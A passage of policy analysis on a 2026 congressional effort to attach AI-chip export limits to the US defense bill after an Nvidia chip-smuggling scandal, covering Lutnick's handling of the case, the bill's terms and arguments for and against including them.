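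The accusation against Lutnick closest to the scandal is that he delayed action against Megaspeed. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reports that people within the administration increasingly believed this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that his department and others had agreed to put Megaspeed on a list of companies that raise national security concerns, but that Commerce "has the pen". Lutnick had also received a highly classified memo warning about Huang's relationship.

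This does not prove that Lutnick was protecting Nvidia. An agency can have good reasons to wait before listing a company, such as to avoid alerting it to an investigation. Commerce also acted after the news broke, issuing its rule on remote access on November 16 and restricting seven Asian firms by the end of the month.

Sen. Andy Kim made a potentially more serious claim. He said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had told House members on December 2 that he had been able to shape Commerce's export rules directly before the department issued them, and that he had shared drafts with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. Sharing unpublished drafts with the Chinese companies the rules would affect goes beyond the comments that companies routinely make on proposed rules, which give agencies technical knowledge they need. If Kim's account is right, it strengthens the case for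 having Congress write the limits, since members at least have to publish a bill before it becomes law.

According to Faisal (2026), in *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing*, Lutnick was due to appear on December 10, backed out, agreed to a closed-door interview, and then on December 2 agreed to testify publicly on December 17. On December 3 the Banking Committee authorized Scott to issue a subpoena if Lutnick failed to appear. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed the motion, and no senator audibly objected.

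Lotz and Pantazi describe the scandal as one of the few issues on which Senate Republicans have broadly defied Trump. The subpoena vote was a fairly low-risk way to defy him, because it was a voice vote with no record of how each member voted, and it will have no effect if Lutnick keeps his promise.

If the Senate follows last year's schedule, it will take its final vote on the defense bill at about the time Lutnick testifies, so the hearing may come too late to change the text. It could have more effect on how the law is carried out, since Commerce would write the tracking rules and certify H200 sales to Congress. Senators who don't trust the department to enforce its current rules have little reason to think new duties alone will fix the problem.

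### The terms and where they stand

According to Faisal, the agreement bans Blackwell sales for at least 18 months, subjects other sales to a 30-day review, limits remote access, and includes tracking rules and the softened MATCH Act. ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China, where it expects to earn about 20 percent of its revenue this year. The permission rule gives the executive branch back some of the discretion the bill's supporters wanted to take away.

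As of December 5, 2026, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Bloomberg had reported that the text could come out that week. Banks was still urging Congress to pass the limits when he spoke in California on December 5. Until the text is public, details such as the wording on remote access could change.

By December 3, Trump had not said publicly whether he would accept the bills. During the Senate hearing, he wrote that the federal investigation of Nvidia "should be strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to continue his work if it found nothing important.

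The White House had already made several efforts to help Huang. Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. Khanna said that Vance had called the board himself to urge it to take Huang back. Gregory Meeks said the White House had also given Huang guidance about his testimony to the House. None of this shows what Trump will do about the defense bill, because his administration could want Huang to run Nvidia and still accept limits on what Nvidia sells.

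Darrell West of Brookings expects Trump to sign the defense bill. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), West argued that Trump wants more defense spending and money for the Iran war, and so "is going to have to sign" the bill with almost anything in it. That is probably right, but Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

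Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI supports the three bills, was more cautious. On the day Scott agreed to them, he estimated up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple would pass. He expected Trump to give lawmakers more control over chips in exchange for Huang's return to Nvidia. No one has reported such a deal, and Huang had already been back for more than a week, so Trump had no need to trade for his return.

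### The remaining case against inclusion

Some conservatives still want Congress to leave the chip provisions out of the defense bill. On November 17, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued for this in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt 2026). He wants to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

It is reasonable to object to the procedure, since the defense bill gives members no practical way to vote for military policy and against a chip ban, and lawmakers may write bad rules during a scandal. But a House committee had approved all three bills months before the scandal. The House's defense bill also carried a measure on voter eligibility, so anyone who objects to unrelated provisions on principle should object to that one too.

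Opponents can also point out that smuggling restricted chips to China is already illegal. This is a good objection to citing the scandal in support of the Blackwell ban, since the suspected problem is evasion of existing rules. It is a weaker objection to tracking, which is meant to help the government find violations.

Congress could also wait for the investigations. It does not yet know whether Megaspeed diverted chips, or why Commerce did not act sooner. The answers could show that officials need better enforcement more than new limits. But if Congress waits, the bills would lapse when its term ends in January, and supporters would have to start again.

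### How much did the scandal cause?

The scandal's clearest effect was on Republican leaders and Nvidia, because the bills' sponsors already supported them:

| People | Before November 2026 | By December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, Warren, Mast and Moolenaar | Supported chip limits in law | Still did |
| Johnson | No known public support for the bills | Favored limiting China's access to chips |
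| Scott | Withheld his support | Agreed to attach all three |
| Huang | Nvidia lobbied to remove or soften them | Conceded smuggling; unclear on the bills |
| Trump | White House reportedly opposed them | No public position |

The scandal does not seem to have made the main terms much tougher. The Blackwell ban was 18 months in July and at least 18 months in December, the H200 could still be licensed, and the servicing rule became milder. The limits on remote access are the terms most closely related to the scandal, and Scott complained about it at the hearing. But McCormick had introduced a bill on remote access in December 2025, and outside groups had asked for such limits in June.

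The House leaders' agreement is harder to explain without the scandal. The bills could have been dropped, as the GAIN AI Act was, since Chalfant had reported in August that the White House opposed them. After November, any Republican who removed the bills would have appeared to be doing Nvidia a favor, and the administration's efforts to get Huang reinstated would have made White House calls against the bills look worse.

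The midterm elections are the main rival explanation. Democrats won control of Congress days before the scandal broke, so Republicans who expected stricter bills from Warren as Banking chair had a reason to settle for an 18-month ban while they could still influence the text. They would have had that reason without the scandal. Because the two events came so close together, the timing of Johnson's and Scott's statements can't show how much each event contributed.
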